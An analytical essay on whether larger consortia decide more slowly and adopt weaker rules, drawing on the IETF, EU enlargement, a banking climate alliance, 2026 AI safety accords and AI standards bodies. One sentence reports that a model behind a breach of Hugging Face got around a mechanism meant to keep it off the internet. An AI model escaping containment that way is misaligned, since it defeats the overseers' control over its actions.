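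The ability to trade concessions also seems to affect how long decisions take. The gap between standards and nonstandards was about five months longer for documents with academic or non-profit authors. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade, since they can't offer patent licences or exchange support across several standards as a large company can.

### Was the IETF also too big?

Simcoe's main result concerns conflict of interest, and it does not rule out a separate effect of size. Comparing standards with nonstandards would not show a delay that large groups caused equally in both. The average time rose by 49 days a year for standards and 31 for nonstandards, so much of the slowdown also affected documents that companies had little reason to contest.

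More participants could explain part of that common delay, but so could more complex technology or a backlog in the steering group of about 20 people that reviews every document. In its 2004 problem statement, the IETF complained that its management structure did not match its size and complexity, and listed the steering group's workload as one of the difficulties. In a 2006 chapter, Simcoe took a preliminary look at how committee size, scope and composition relate to delay, and documented a significant slowdown that coincided with commercialisation. Attendance was also growing then, so we can't tell from the timing alone which was responsible.

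Later figures make headcount a less likely main cause. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues found in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (2021) that the time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. These figures aren't directly comparable with Simcoe's because they are grouped by year of publication and include all types of document. Yet the number of people involved peaked in 2006, according to Perkins in *An Empirical Analysis of the Internet Engineering Task Force with Computational Methods* (2024). If headcount had been the main cause, delays should have eased as participation fell. The documents did become more demanding. The median number of revisions doubled, and new drafts cited more earlier documents, which gave authors more to check and reconcile.

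Most of the delay also arises in groups much smaller than the IETF. In Huitema's *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, the average document took three years and four months, including two years and ten months in the working group. In Simcoe's earlier data, typically only about nine organisations had submitted drafts to the working group concerned. Perkins reports that the best-connected 10% of participants in the wider community send 60% of the emails. A large consortium can therefore be slow because one of its small committees is slow, and cutting the total membership wouldn't necessarily help.

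### Waiting for the other side to give in

Simcoe's bargaining model allows members to make concessions. In Farrell and Simcoe's model they can't, so the result is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give in first.

In their model, two companies each propose a standard. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. When they adopt a standard of quality $q$, the winner gets $Wq$ and the loser gets $Lq$. Their measure of vested interest is

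$$v = \frac{W-L}{L}$$

so $v = 1$ means that the winner gets twice as much as the loser. A company with a good proposal gains more from winning and holds out longer. The weaker proposal therefore drops out first, and the better one wins, but the delay grows in proportion to $v$.

Suppose that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Farrell and Simcoe's general solution then means that a company with a proposal of quality $q$ gives in after

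$$t(q) = -\frac{v}{r}\ln(1-q^2)$$

years, where $r$ is the annual discount rate. With $v = 1$ and a discount rate of 10%, a company with a proposal of quality 0.5 holds out for 2.9 years. One with a proposal of quality 0.9 holds out for 16.6 years. The longest delays therefore occur when both proposals are excellent and it hardly matters which one wins.

A neutral participant who doesn't know which proposal is better can still help by waiting until weak proposals have probably dropped out and then choosing at random between any that remain. In this example, the best time to step in is when every company with a proposal of quality below $1/(1+2v)$ would already have given in. The table shows the outcome's expected value after allowing for delay, on a scale where 100 is a perfect proposal that the companies adopt immediately.

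| How the dispute ends | Winner gets twice as much as loser | Winner gets three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| The companies adopt the better proposal at once | 67 | 67 |
| One company eventually gives in | 53 | 46 |
| The companies toss a coin at the start | 50 | 50 |
| A neutral party waits, then chooses at random | 57 | 55 |

When the winner gets three times as much, fighting to the end is worse than tossing a coin immediately. A neutral party does better than either because it removes the worst proposals without letting two good ones block each other for years.

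Two rival companies are enough to cause these delays, so a consortium of any size could have them. Admitting neutral members might even speed up decisions if the voting rule lets them break a deadlock. If decisions must be unanimous, the same members would only add vetoes. ANSI's rules encourage a mixed membership by preventing any single interest group, such as producers or users, from holding a majority in the deciding body. In an AI consortium, universities or business customers could cast the deciding votes between developers, although a university that relies on one developer for research money would hardly be neutral. Farrell and Simcoe point out that users have interests of their own, and that a formal rule of choosing proposals at random could encourage companies to submit poor ones. They also doubt that more meetings would help much when members are mainly waiting for each other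 to give in.

### European Union enlargement

The European Union provides a more direct test of size, because its membership has grown in sudden steps. The Council, in which national governments vote on laws, went from 15 members to 25 on 1 May 2004. Researchers disagree about whether such enlargements slowed it. *Too Big to Run?* (Hertz and Leuffen, 2011) compared successive enlargements and found that a larger membership slowed law-making. *The Impact of the Eastern Enlargement on the Decision-Making Capacity of the European Union* (Toshkov, 2017) focused on the 2004 enlargement and found little sign that it had damaged the EU's ability to pass laws.

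The two studies cover different periods, and an effect seen across several enlargements needn't appear in every one. The EU also changed its procedures as it grew. Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, and the Single European Act extended majority voting the following year. Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, found that majority voting sped up decisions and that giving the European Parliament a greater role slowed them down. Simply comparing speeds before and after an enlargement would mix these effects with the effect of the new members. After 2004, the Council and Parliament also settled many more laws at the first reading, often through informal talks between a few negotiators. If they did this partly to cope with the larger membership, stable speeds could mean that enlargement caused a problem that the EU then contained.

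The voting rule also limits what other organisations can learn from the EU. Most EU laws now need support from 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population, so a new member can't veto them alone. The Council still requires unanimity on taxation and most foreign policy, so each new member can veto decisions in those areas. A consortium that acts only when every company agrees is more like the Council voting unanimously than like ordinary EU law-making.

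## Do shared rules get weaker as more companies join?

A consortium that needs every member's consent can avoid deadlock by asking less of its members. In a simple model, this makes the common rule much weaker as companies join. The model assumes that all members must accept the same rule and that anyone may join, but a consortium can change both conditions. The historical evidence also does not fit the model neatly. The members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate coalition, loosened their common target only after the alliance had begun to shrink. In AI, a group of just six companies has signed a text with no measurable limits.

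### The laxest member decides

Suppose each company has a preferred level of strictness, which is a random number between 0 (no rule) and 1 (the strictest rule anyone proposes). If the rule needs unanimous consent, the company with the lowest preference can refuse anything stricter, so the rule falls to its level. The lowest of $n$ preferences is above $x$ only if all of them are, which has a probability of $(1-x)^n$. On average, the rule is therefore

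$$\int_0^1 (1-x)^n \, dx = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

Under majority voting, the group adopts the middle preference, because a majority would vote down anything stricter or laxer. The middle preference averages 0.5 for a group of any size. The last column of the table gives its standard deviation, which is how far it typically falls from 0.5.

| Members | Average rule under unanimity | Average rule under majority voting | Typical variation under majority voting |
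|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Under unanimity, rules weaken most as the first few companies join. A company alone would choose a rule of 0.5 on average. With six companies the average falls to 0.14, and with 100 it falls to 0.01. A consortium that gives every member a veto therefore can't keep its rules strong just by staying as small as the Frontier Model Forum.

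The model probably underestimates how strict a large group's rule would be. If the alternative is no rule, the laxest company might accept a stricter rule than it would like. If it minds a rule being too strict as much as it minds one being too lax, it would accept up to twice its preferred strictness, but with 100 members this raises the average only to 0.02. Blocs would have a larger effect, since the average would be 1/6, or about 0.17, if the 100 members formed five blocs, each with a single preference.

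An entry requirement helps most of all. If founders admit only companies with a preference of at least 0.6, the average rule under unanimity is

$$0.6 + \frac{0.4}{n+1}$$

which is 0.70 with three members, 0.64 with ten and 0.60 with 100. Size now makes little difference, because nobody in the group is very lax. The Forum's condition that a member must have review processes that could delay or suspend a release works in this way, at least on paper. The cost is that the companies most in need of a rule stay outside it.

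### When the outvoted leave

Under majority voting, a voluntary consortium can lose the companies that find its rules too strict. Suppose 100 companies have preferred levels of strictness spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a company leaves if the rule is more than 0.3 stricter than it would like. The first vote sets the rule at 0.5, and the 20 companies that prefer the laxest rules leave. The middle preference among the remaining 80 is 0.6, so the rule tightens to 0.6 and another ten leave. This continues until about 60 members remain, with a rule of 0.7.

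Strict companies have less reason to leave, since they can always do more than the rule requires, but they may still object to sharing a label with laxer companies. If companies at both ends leave when the rule is more than 0.3 away from their preference, 60 members again remain, but the rule stays at 0.5. A majority-rule consortium can thus keep a fairly strict rule as it grows, but end up with a narrower range of members. Counting members only after the departures would make it look as if the smaller group was stricter because it was small.

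### Admitting reluctant members late

The order in which members join can also protect a rule. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) studies international organisations, which, like consortia, depend on voluntary membership. It shows why governments that want deep cooperation might start with the most willing countries and admit the others later, according to their preferences. Political scientists call the result a structure-induced equilibrium, a stable outcome that depends on the group's procedures as well as on what its members want.

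A small example shows how procedure can have this effect. Suppose five companies prefer strictness levels of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. If all five negotiate at once and each has a veto, the rule is 0.2. If the first three start alone, it is 0.7. Suppose also that the benefits of membership, such as access to warnings or a better reputation with customers, make up for a rule up to 0.4 stricter than a company would like. The fourth company then joins under the 0.7 rule, and it can't weaken the rule afterwards because any change also needs the founders' consent. The fifth stays out unless the benefits grow, because the rule is 0.5 stricter than it wants.

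The veto that pulled the rule down to 0.2 in the first case keeps it at 0.7 in the second. But it also lets the fourth company block a stricter rule, even if the founders all came to want 0.8 after a serious accident. This is a serious drawback when the technology changes quickly, because a safeguard that was strict for one generation of models may be inadequate for the next.

Downs and colleagues conclude that admitting countries in sequence "dramatically mitigates the breadth-depth trade-off". They tested the idea against the history of the European Union and 20 environmental agreements. This kind of evidence can't fully separate the effect of the order of entry from the effect of the founders' enthusiasm. Countries that already want to cooperate deeply are more likely to start a small club, and their agreement might have become deep even if they had admitted everyone at the start.

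### Different obligations for different members

Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that the trade-off arises because every member has to accept the same level of obligation. If members can take on different levels, a reluctant country can join with a light obligation, and the others don't have to reduce theirs.

In the example above, a single rule for all five companies would be set at 0.2. If each company instead bound itself to its own preferred level, the average would be 0.58. That average could rise further if companies offered a little more in return for extra effort from their rivals. Vetoes would matter little, because no company would need the others' permission to promise more.

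Letting members accept different obligations works less well for some of a consortium's jobs. A common scale for rating jailbreaks, for example, is useful only if every member uses it. Competition also makes unequal obligations harder to sustain. A developer that agrees to three months of testing may lose customers to one that agrees to three weeks, and it might then insist on equal terms or promise less testing. Governments that cut pollution face a similar problem when factories can move abroad.

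Flexible obligations can also require very little. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came close to Gilligan's arrangement, because each signatory wrote its own framework and none had to accept a common threshold. This made a broad agreement possible, but it also let any company write an undemanding framework. The agreement's depth therefore depends on the individual frameworks, and readers can't judge it from the common text.

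World trade offers some evidence on the other side. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in the late 1940s with 23 members, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, has more than 160. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of both institutions, uses a gravity model to estimate how much extra trade goes with membership, after accounting for such things as the size of two countries' economies and the distance between them. The estimated effect was largest when each institution had the fewest members, declined as more countries joined, and eventually became statistically insignificant.

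That result fits the trade-off, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the newcomers weakened the founders' commitments. Many developing countries joined the GATT on easier terms, so adding them would lower the average effect of membership even if every founder kept its tariffs as low as before. Gilligan considers that kind of growth harmless. Tariffs also fell in many countries outside the system during the same decades, which narrowed the gap between members and non-members. To find dilution in the model's sense, a study would have to show that existing members did less after others joined.

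### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is a closer comparison, because its members were competing companies. It began in April 2021 with 43 banks and the backing of the United Nations Environment Programme. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050. They also had to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner, in line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Each bank chose its own targets for the most polluting sectors, so members shared a minimum standard but had different individual obligations.

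The alliance kept its 1.5°C requirement as membership more than tripled, to over 140 banks, although the simple model would predict a weaker rule. In 2024, when the alliance was near its largest, members also extended their guidelines to cover emissions from the share and bond issues that banks arrange for clients.

Goldman Sachs left the alliance on 6 December 2024, and the other five of the six largest American banks had followed by 7 January 2025. Canada's biggest banks left early in the year, as did several in Japan. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the target to well below 2°C, while still striving for 1.5°C. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. The alliance suspended its work later that month and closed in October, leaving its guidance available for any bank to use.

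On this record, growth isn't a good explanation for the weaker target, because the alliance kept the rule while it was growing and relaxed it while it was shrinking. Bank of America, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and HSBC were all among the original 43 members, so the trouble wasn't confined to reluctant latecomers.

Outside pressure fits the timing better. Republican attorneys general from 19 US states opened an investigation into the six banks' membership in 2022, and members of Congress accused such alliances of breaking antitrust law. All six banks left in the weeks between Donald Trump's election and inauguration. An alliance of only those six would have faced the same investigation. Several of them said they would keep their own climate targets, which suggests that membership itself had become a liability.

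The loosening in April also doesn't fit the exit model. When lax members leave, the middle preference among the others should rise and the rule should tighten. Either the remaining banks had themselves become less willing to accept a strict rule, or they feared that more banks would leave. Pressure from politicians could explain both. Another reason had little to do with politics or size. The world was not reducing emissions fast enough to meet the 1.5°C goal, and a bank can't easily align its loans with a goal that its borrowers are missing.

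The group's size may still have played a part. With 140 banks, it was a more conspicuous target than a group of ten, and it spanned countries with very different climate policies, which made a single temperature goal harder to defend. The six American banks that left were only about 4% of the membership, but their departure did disproportionate damage because they included some of the largest lenders in the world. Losing six small banks would probably not have set off an exodus.

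The vote did have the drawback that majority voting has in the model. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, left after the members relaxed the target. By then the alliance had lost some banks that found membership too risky and at least one that found the rule too weak.

### Six companies and a one-page accord

Three AI agreements from late 2026 allow a rough test of whether having many members is the main cause of weak rules. If it is, small groups of companies should sign demanding ones.

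President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is his administration's current term for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator should check it independently. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

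These are sensible precautions, and outside audits could be more than a formality, but the accord is cautiously worded. Connor Martin, who used to help negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, examines the wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The agreements he worked on had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies write that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and Martin finds a plain "will" only in their promise to meet regularly and establish standards. His reading is a little harsh, because the signatories add in the closing lines that they are "committed" to the controls and audits whether or not the law requires them. But they set no date and no measure of success.

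*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six signatories had already adopted several of the accord's practices, including guardrails against cyberattacks. Those parts of the accord require little change from the companies, and complying with them wouldn't guarantee safety. The month before, OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

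The group became more specific on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, when company leaders and the administration's AI task force set deadlines. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, gives 31 December 2026 for internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and 31 January 2027 for internal controls and board committees. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding, whereas Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that describes the accord itself as nonbinding. The difference hardly matters in practice so far, because nobody has announced a penalty for missing the deadlines. Agreeing on these deadlines with 140 companies would probably have taken longer.

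### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security had a longer and more varied list of signatories. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced it on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and six governments and notes that the text remains open to new endorsements. The companies range from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

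In some ways the developers promised more in Paris than in Washington. They committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. But they didn't agree on a level of danger at which anyone must use those mechanisms. Their promise on outside testing is so qualified that it may not require anything new. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

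The declaration's signatories "recognize the value" of sharing information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration had no enforcement power.

The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. King Charles III had invited developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and about two months of negotiation came next. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. According to LaCasse, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The ten principles call for models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", human control of them, prudence, fairness and respect for human dignity. It is unclear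 whether the principles are binding.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 6 companies and the US president | 10 companies and 6 governments at first | At least 5 companies |
| Deadlines | None in the text; four set in December, for 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None | None reported |
| Measurable limits on risk | None | None | None reported |
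| Outside checks | External auditor or evaluator for each company | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | None reported |
| Penalties | None announced | None | None reported |

### Why a short list can still sign a weak text

The six companies in the accord accepted a firmer role for outside auditors than the ten that signed in Paris, and they now have deadlines. The Paris signatories went further on disclosure and shutdown. Neither group set a limit on risk or a penalty, so the text with more signatories isn't clearly weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three texts, so it's harder to blame any one text's weakness on which companies signed it.

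This doesn't refute the model, which predicts a weak rule with as few as six members if each has a veto. A fairer test is to compare the accord with what its signatories wrote alone. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each have their own framework for severe risks. Such frameworks usually include capability thresholds, but the accord has none. The model predicts this loss of detail between one company and six.

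The difference may have another cause. A company can revise its own framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient, but if it broke a precise joint promise, it would have to explain itself to five rivals and a president. Companies might therefore be vague whenever someone else could hold them to their words, in which case an agreement between two companies would be almost as vague as one between 20.

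The expectation that more companies will join could also weaken rules from the start. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start and one "that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). If the founders wanted every other developer to sign later, they had a reason to keep the terms easy from the beginning, and an accord with six signatories can then be as weak as one written for 60. Downs and colleagues' strategy instead depends on founders agreeing on strict terms before the reluctant companies join.

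Two other causes don't depend on the number of companies. One is commercial. Martin argues that companies will move money and staff from capabilities to safety only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much as one spent on capabilities, and the accord does nothing to change that. The other is the host's preference. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal AI legislation. Trump also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A government that wanted stricter terms could have asked the same six companies for them, though some might then have refused to sign.

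Google, Meta, China and the United States didn't sign the Paris text despite its weak terms, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Google signed the Dumfries House Principles within weeks and had signed the accord in September, so it can't have objected to all joint declarations. If the drafters weakened the Paris text to attract the largest companies, they still didn't get the broad support they wanted.

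## How have large committees fared at writing technical standards?

Unlike a declaration, a technical standard needs thresholds and tests so that engineers can check whether a product complies. Large groups have had mixed results with this kind of writing. One group spent more than seven years on a privacy standard for the web and closed without finishing it. The committee writing standards for the EU AI Act missed its first deadline by about a year and a half. But an EU code of practice and a safety benchmark for chatbots came out close to schedule. Group size explains little of the difference, since the code had by far the most participants.

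| | Do Not Track | AI Act standards (JTC 21) | EU Code of Practice | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People taking part | More than 100 | About 200 at one meeting | About 1,000 | Dozens of authors on its technical paper |
| Who wrote the text | Editors from opposing camps | Working groups, plus a small drafting group for six late drafts | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs | One working group of companies, universities and non-profits |
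| How disputes ended | Chairs chose the option with the weakest objections | Meetings to resolve comments, then national votes | Chairs decided after each round of comments | Inside the working group, with no outside vote |
| Planned date | Mid-2012 | April 2025, then August 2025 | 2 May 2025 | End of 2024 |
| Actual date | Closed unfinished in January 2019 | First standard in July 2026, others still in development in October | 10 July 2025 | 4 December 2024 |
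| Use | Very little | Too early to judge | Most leading Western developers signed | Published grades for frontier models |

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent websites a signal asking them not to track the user. The signal didn't block anything, so it worked only if the company receiving it chose to respond. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, formed a working group in September 2011 to define how companies should respond.

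A second document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), defines what a company must do when it receives the signal. This was harder to specify than the signal's format. Privacy groups wanted companies to stop collecting records of what people did across other companies' websites. Advertisers were more willing to stop using those records to choose ads, but they wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research and counting how many people had seen an ad.

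Another dispute began in 2012, when Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default setting did not show what the user wanted. They also had a commercial reason to object, because they would lose far more money if every Explorer user sent the signal than if only the few who change their settings did.

The editors of the compliance document came from both sides. At various times they included two people from Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, and two from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The editors could record what the group had agreed, but only the chairs could settle its disputes. The chairs asked for written objections to each option and chose the option with the weakest objections.

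In July 2013 the chairs rejected the advertisers' proposal, and the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, left two months later. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that W3C nevertheless promised to carry on "with renewed momentum". The group then polled its members on whether to continue. According to Consumer Watchdog, two of the three co-chairs supported the existing plan but would have preferred to finish a basic tool first and return to the other issues later.

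Both documents became candidate standards, the stage at which W3C looks for evidence that companies will use a text. They had few users. O'Neill's correspondence on the group's mailing list includes a message noting "no input from adopters of the technology". W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 and reissued the documents as notes, which aren't standards. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* gives lack of deployment as the reason. Baycloud, a company that took part, blamed browser makers for barely trying to build the feature for recording consent, and advertisers for refusing to respect the signal.

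Secure Privacy, which sells consent management software, says the project had over 100 stakeholders. It also quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who took part, and his account explains the failure better than size does. He thought the project could have succeeded only if failing to agree would have left the advertising industry worse off.

A simple model shows what this would have required. Suppose that honouring the signal costs an advertising network a share $c$ of its revenue. If the talks fail, a law follows with probability $q$ and costs the network a share $L$. The network gains from an agreement only if

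$$c < qL$$

Suppose the voluntary Do Not Track standard would cost an advertising network 10% of revenue and a law would cost it 30%. The network should agree to the standard only if it thinks the chance of a law is above one in three. The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed Do Not Track, but Congress never gave it the power to enforce the signal, so advertisers had little to fear. In Farrell and Simcoe's war of attrition, both companies lose money while they hold out, but the advertisers kept earning money from tracking for as long as the Do Not Track talks lasted. Even a committee of one advertiser and one privacy group would have had this problem.

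### The standards behind the EU AI Act

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. Its most important job is to write harmonised standards for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Without a standard, each company must work out for itself how to show, for instance, that its risk management is good enough.

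The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and then the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

The committee's size may have contributed to the delay. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory and lists consensus-building among the causes. He also points out that the Act requires standards in areas where there was no established practice to write down. A small committee would also have had to invent methods for those areas.

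Commission officials instead blamed the delay largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They were speaking at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, for which around 200 people from 22 European countries registered. The same issue notes that the draft on datasets needed more contributions, so even a committee this large can evidently have too few people who can write a particular document.

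A large committee can also receive too many comments. In late 2025 a working group was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft on risk management. If the whole group spent ten minutes on each, it would need about 67 hours. More participants probably mean more requests, although some will make the same point. Settling disagreements within each country first could limit the number.

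In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. Normally, a working group prepares a draft, anyone can comment on it during a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies then hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out two shortcuts:

- A small group of experts who were already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see them for information and final comments.
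- If the result of the public enquiry was positive, the draft would skip the formal vote. The committee would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

The boards wanted the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026, and the committee set strict time limits for resolving comments.

CEN and CENELEC have completed one standard, EN 18286, which describes the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have, including how the provider controls and documents a system over its lifetime. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The shortcuts probably contributed little. The draft was almost ready for public enquiry when the boards met, so it is unlikely to have been one of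 the six, and the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that it still went through a formal approval vote.

The other standards requested for the Act were still in development in late October 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity among them. As of December 2026, less than a month remains to meet the boards' target, and the small drafting group has not yet shown that it can deliver a finished standard. By early October the Commission had also proposed replacing the whole regulation on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

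Late standards are one of the stated reasons for the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 that postpones the rules on high-risk systems. Most of those rules were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The delay has therefore given companies that dislike the rules at least an extra year before they apply. This weakens the incentive to finish the remaining standards quickly, though it doesn't mean that anyone stalled on purpose.

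### Could Europe have used an international standard?

JTC 21 had existing work to draw on. The joint committee on AI of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in 2023.

Working through ISO and IEC isn't obviously faster. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, has complained that one of their AI standards took far too long, at four to five years. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls it only the "AI risk management standard". That sounds more like ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management that also came out in 2023, than ISO/IEC 42001. The joint committee dates from 2017, so either could plausibly have taken four to five years. Meserole is not a neutral judge, because he runs a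 body of six companies that can publish guidance without a vote by dozens of countries. But his complaint has some force, because the AI models of 2018 were far less capable than those on sale in 2023.

The European Commission also decided that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fit the Act's requirement for quality management. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the standard and the Act have different aims and use different concepts of "risk". JTC 21 had already declined to develop two other key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Part of the delay therefore comes from writing standards to match a particular law.

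### A thousand commenters and 13 authors

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, began to apply on 2 August 2025. These rules had no harmonised standards either, and by October 2026 the Commission had still not requested any. The Act instead provided for a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025, to explain how developers could comply.

About 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society groups and governments signed up to take part. The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, who led four working groups and wrote the text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against the most serious risks. Participants attended meetings and commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July, about ten weeks late but before the new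 rules took effect.

The most important difference from JTC 21 was probably that participants had no vote on the text. The chairs had to consider comments, but they could reject one without persuading the person who made it. Another 100 participants would have given the chairs more to read, but none of them could have blocked the text. The Commission and the member states then had to approve the result.

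Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond what the Act required. Meta still had to comply with the law. In the model used above for Do Not Track, $q$ was already 1 because the law had passed, and the Code offered a clearer way to comply with it. The chairs could therefore expect many companies to sign a text they would have written differently.

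The Code is less useful to a company than a harmonised standard would be. The Commission treats the Code as a practical way to show compliance, but European Parliament Research points out that only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. The Code is also easier to write in some ways, because a developer can satisfy much of it by producing its own risk framework and explaining its choices. A standard for high-risk systems has to give requirements that an assessor can check the same way at every company.

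### AILuminate

MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium, had promised a safety benchmark by the end of 2024 and released AILuminate 1.0 on 4 December that year. It tests whether a chatbot gives harmful responses in 12 hazard categories. Testers send the chatbot a large set of prompts, and an automated evaluator judges the responses. MLCommons built the evaluator by combining and adjusting several existing safety models.

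MLCommons' AI Risk and Reliability working group wrote the AILuminate benchmark. KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* lists members from Stanford, Columbia and Eindhoven University of Technology, civil society groups, and companies including Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes the development process as open.

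The group kept to its schedule partly by limiting what it measured. According to MLCommons, the first version covered only English and exchanges of one prompt and one response, so it left out hazards that appear over a longer conversation, such as some forms of bias. A French version followed in February 2025, and in May MLCommons published updated grades and announced further expansion. Starting narrow and expanding later is much easier for a benchmark than for a legal standard, because a company that relies on an incomplete legal standard may break the law.

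Several of the companies that helped write the test also sell models that it grades, so they could have had an interest in making it easy. One safeguard is that, according to MLCommons (2025), none of the models it graded had advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the evaluator. This stops a developer from training a model to pass those particular prompts, but it doesn't stop the working group from choosing categories in which all the models do well.

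Outside researchers use the benchmark's results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several frontier models earned grades of "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, and that all the models it covers did worse when testers tried to jailbreak them. This is modest uptake. A developer can accept a grade without changing its model, so it had much less reason to fight over the benchmark than advertisers had over Do Not Track.

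### Should a few people write for everyone else?

The Code of Practice is the best argument for consulting many people but having only a few write. It drew input from far more people than JTC 21 did and took ten months to finish. The Do Not Track group also had only a few editors, but they had to write text that a divided group would accept. Having few writers probably helps only if they also have the authority to decide.

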